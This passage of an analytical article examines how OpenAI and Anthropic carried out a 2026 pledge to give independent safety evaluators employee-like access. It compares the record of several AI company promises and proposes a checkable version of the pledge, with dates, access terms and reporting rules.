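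OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI had been investigating a leak weeks earlier, so it had some reason to be careful about who could read its internal messages.

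Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, was harsher, calling Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He and Balesni are in dispute with the company, and Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued it, but their main complaint about access matches Transluce's own account.

The agreements are still a clear improvement on what came before. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. Apollo will have four months, and Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks with broader access.

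The assessors also won the right to describe the limits of their work. Apollo Research calls this an essential part of its agreement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and give its full findings to the board committee that oversees safety.

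It is unclear how much of this OpenAI did because of the pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord, and that California sued it the same week over incidents including the Hugging Face attack. thezvi accepts that the agreements may well satisfy the Accord, but is worried because OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

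### Anthropic's progress on the same pledge

Anthropic moved faster and gave more access. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors.

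Anthropic's employees can talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)).

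Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish their findings. The exception for architecture could also matter a great deal, because if a developer adopted a design that made its models' reasoning harder to read, evaluators who could not discuss the design might struggle to judge how serious the problem was.

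METR published a report on Anthropic three weeks later, but it is not a fair test of the new terms. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it.

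According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any information from the report that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped other developers speed up. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions, which were awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

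### Which kinds of promise do companies keep?

The table compares some of the AI promises whose results are at least partly known.

| Promise | Terms | Who could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: let its Project Maven contract lapse (2018) | One action, one date | Staff and the Pentagon | Kept |
| Google: build no AI for weapons (2018) | One limit, no end date | Mainly staff | Withdrawn in 2025 |
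| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | One action, triggered by the company's own tests | Mainly Anthropic | Withdrawn in 2026 |
| OpenAI: 20 per cent of computing power (2023) | A quantity and a period, both ambiguous | Only OpenAI | Disputed |
| Google: publish safety reports (2024) | One action, unclear timing | Anyone | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators (2026) | One action, no known date | The evaluators | Largely kept so far |
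| OpenAI: match Anthropic on evaluators (2026) | One action, no known date | The evaluators | Partly kept so far |

Companies seem more likely to keep a promise that names a specific action, but naming one is not enough. Google's promises on Maven and on weapons were both fairly clear. The Maven promise required a single decision within a year, whereas the weapons promise required Google to keep turning down business while its rivals accepted it. Anthropic's promise to pause had a similar weakness, because it would have become harder to keep as competition increased.

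A pledged quantity is of little use if nobody outside the company can measure it. The public learned that the Superalignment team had gone short of computing power only after ten months, two resignations and accounts from anonymous sources. But the public knew that the embedded evaluators' access fell short of the pledge as soon as OpenAI announced the agreements, because Transluce had already said so.

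A deadline makes it harder for a company to describe a broken promise as a delayed one. Altman's pledge apparently had no deadline, so OpenAI can present its pilots as a first phase. The cage-free egg pledges had deadlines, and most companies met them, but campaigners also kept checking on the companies, so the deadlines may not be the only reason.

The AI cases provide very little evidence about the effect of penalties, because none of the seven promises carried a fine when the company made it. A company that broke one mainly risked bad publicity. California and the European Union can now fine developers, but it is too early to tell whether these powers make companies keep their word more often.

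Seven promises by three companies are too few to establish a general rule. They are well known partly because people argued about them, and a promise that a company quietly kept may never have made the news. The companies also differ in ways unrelated to how their promises were worded. Anthropic had already worked with METR for a year and was carrying out its own plan, while OpenAI was matching a plan that a rival had published the same day.

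Precise promises may also look more reliable than they are. A company that doubts it will keep a promise has good reason to word it vaguely, so precision may be a sign that the company already intended to act. On the other hand, outsiders can rarely prove that a company has broken a vague promise, which makes vague promises look better kept. A fairer comparison would follow many promises by the same companies from the day they made them and record the wording before anyone knew the results.

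### A checkable version of the pledge

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that the company has met it. "Give independent evaluators employee-like access" does neither. A staff group or regulator could ask a developer for the following instead:

- Evaluators: at least six people from an organisation that owns no shares in the developer and whose payment does not depend on its findings. The developer may reject individuals only for stated security reasons or conflicts of interest.
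- Dates: they start by 1 March 2027 and stay for at least a year.
- Access: they can use the same code, training records and internal messages as the developer's own risk assessors, and talk to any employee without asking permission. The developer publishes a short list of exceptions before they start.
- Reports: they publish their findings every three months. The developer can remove only material on the list of exceptions, and the evaluators can say what it removed or refused to show them.
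- Default: if the developer misses the start date or withdraws access, it stops using new models for its own AI research until the evaluators are in place.

Most of these terms have some precedent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators the same access as staff who do similar work, Anthropic agreed its exceptions with METR in advance, and Transluce can report what OpenAI refuses. Without special access, an outsider could check the dates, the number of evaluators and whether the reports were published. The evaluators would have to judge whether their access matched that of staff, but they would be free to say if it did not.

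Of the terms, a developer would be most likely to refuse the penalty, since it could halt valuable work over a minor dispute about access. Outsiders would also struggle to see whether the developer had really stopped work. A weaker version could require the developer to publish an explanation within a week of missing the date. That would be a much smaller burden, and anyone could tell whether the developer had complied.
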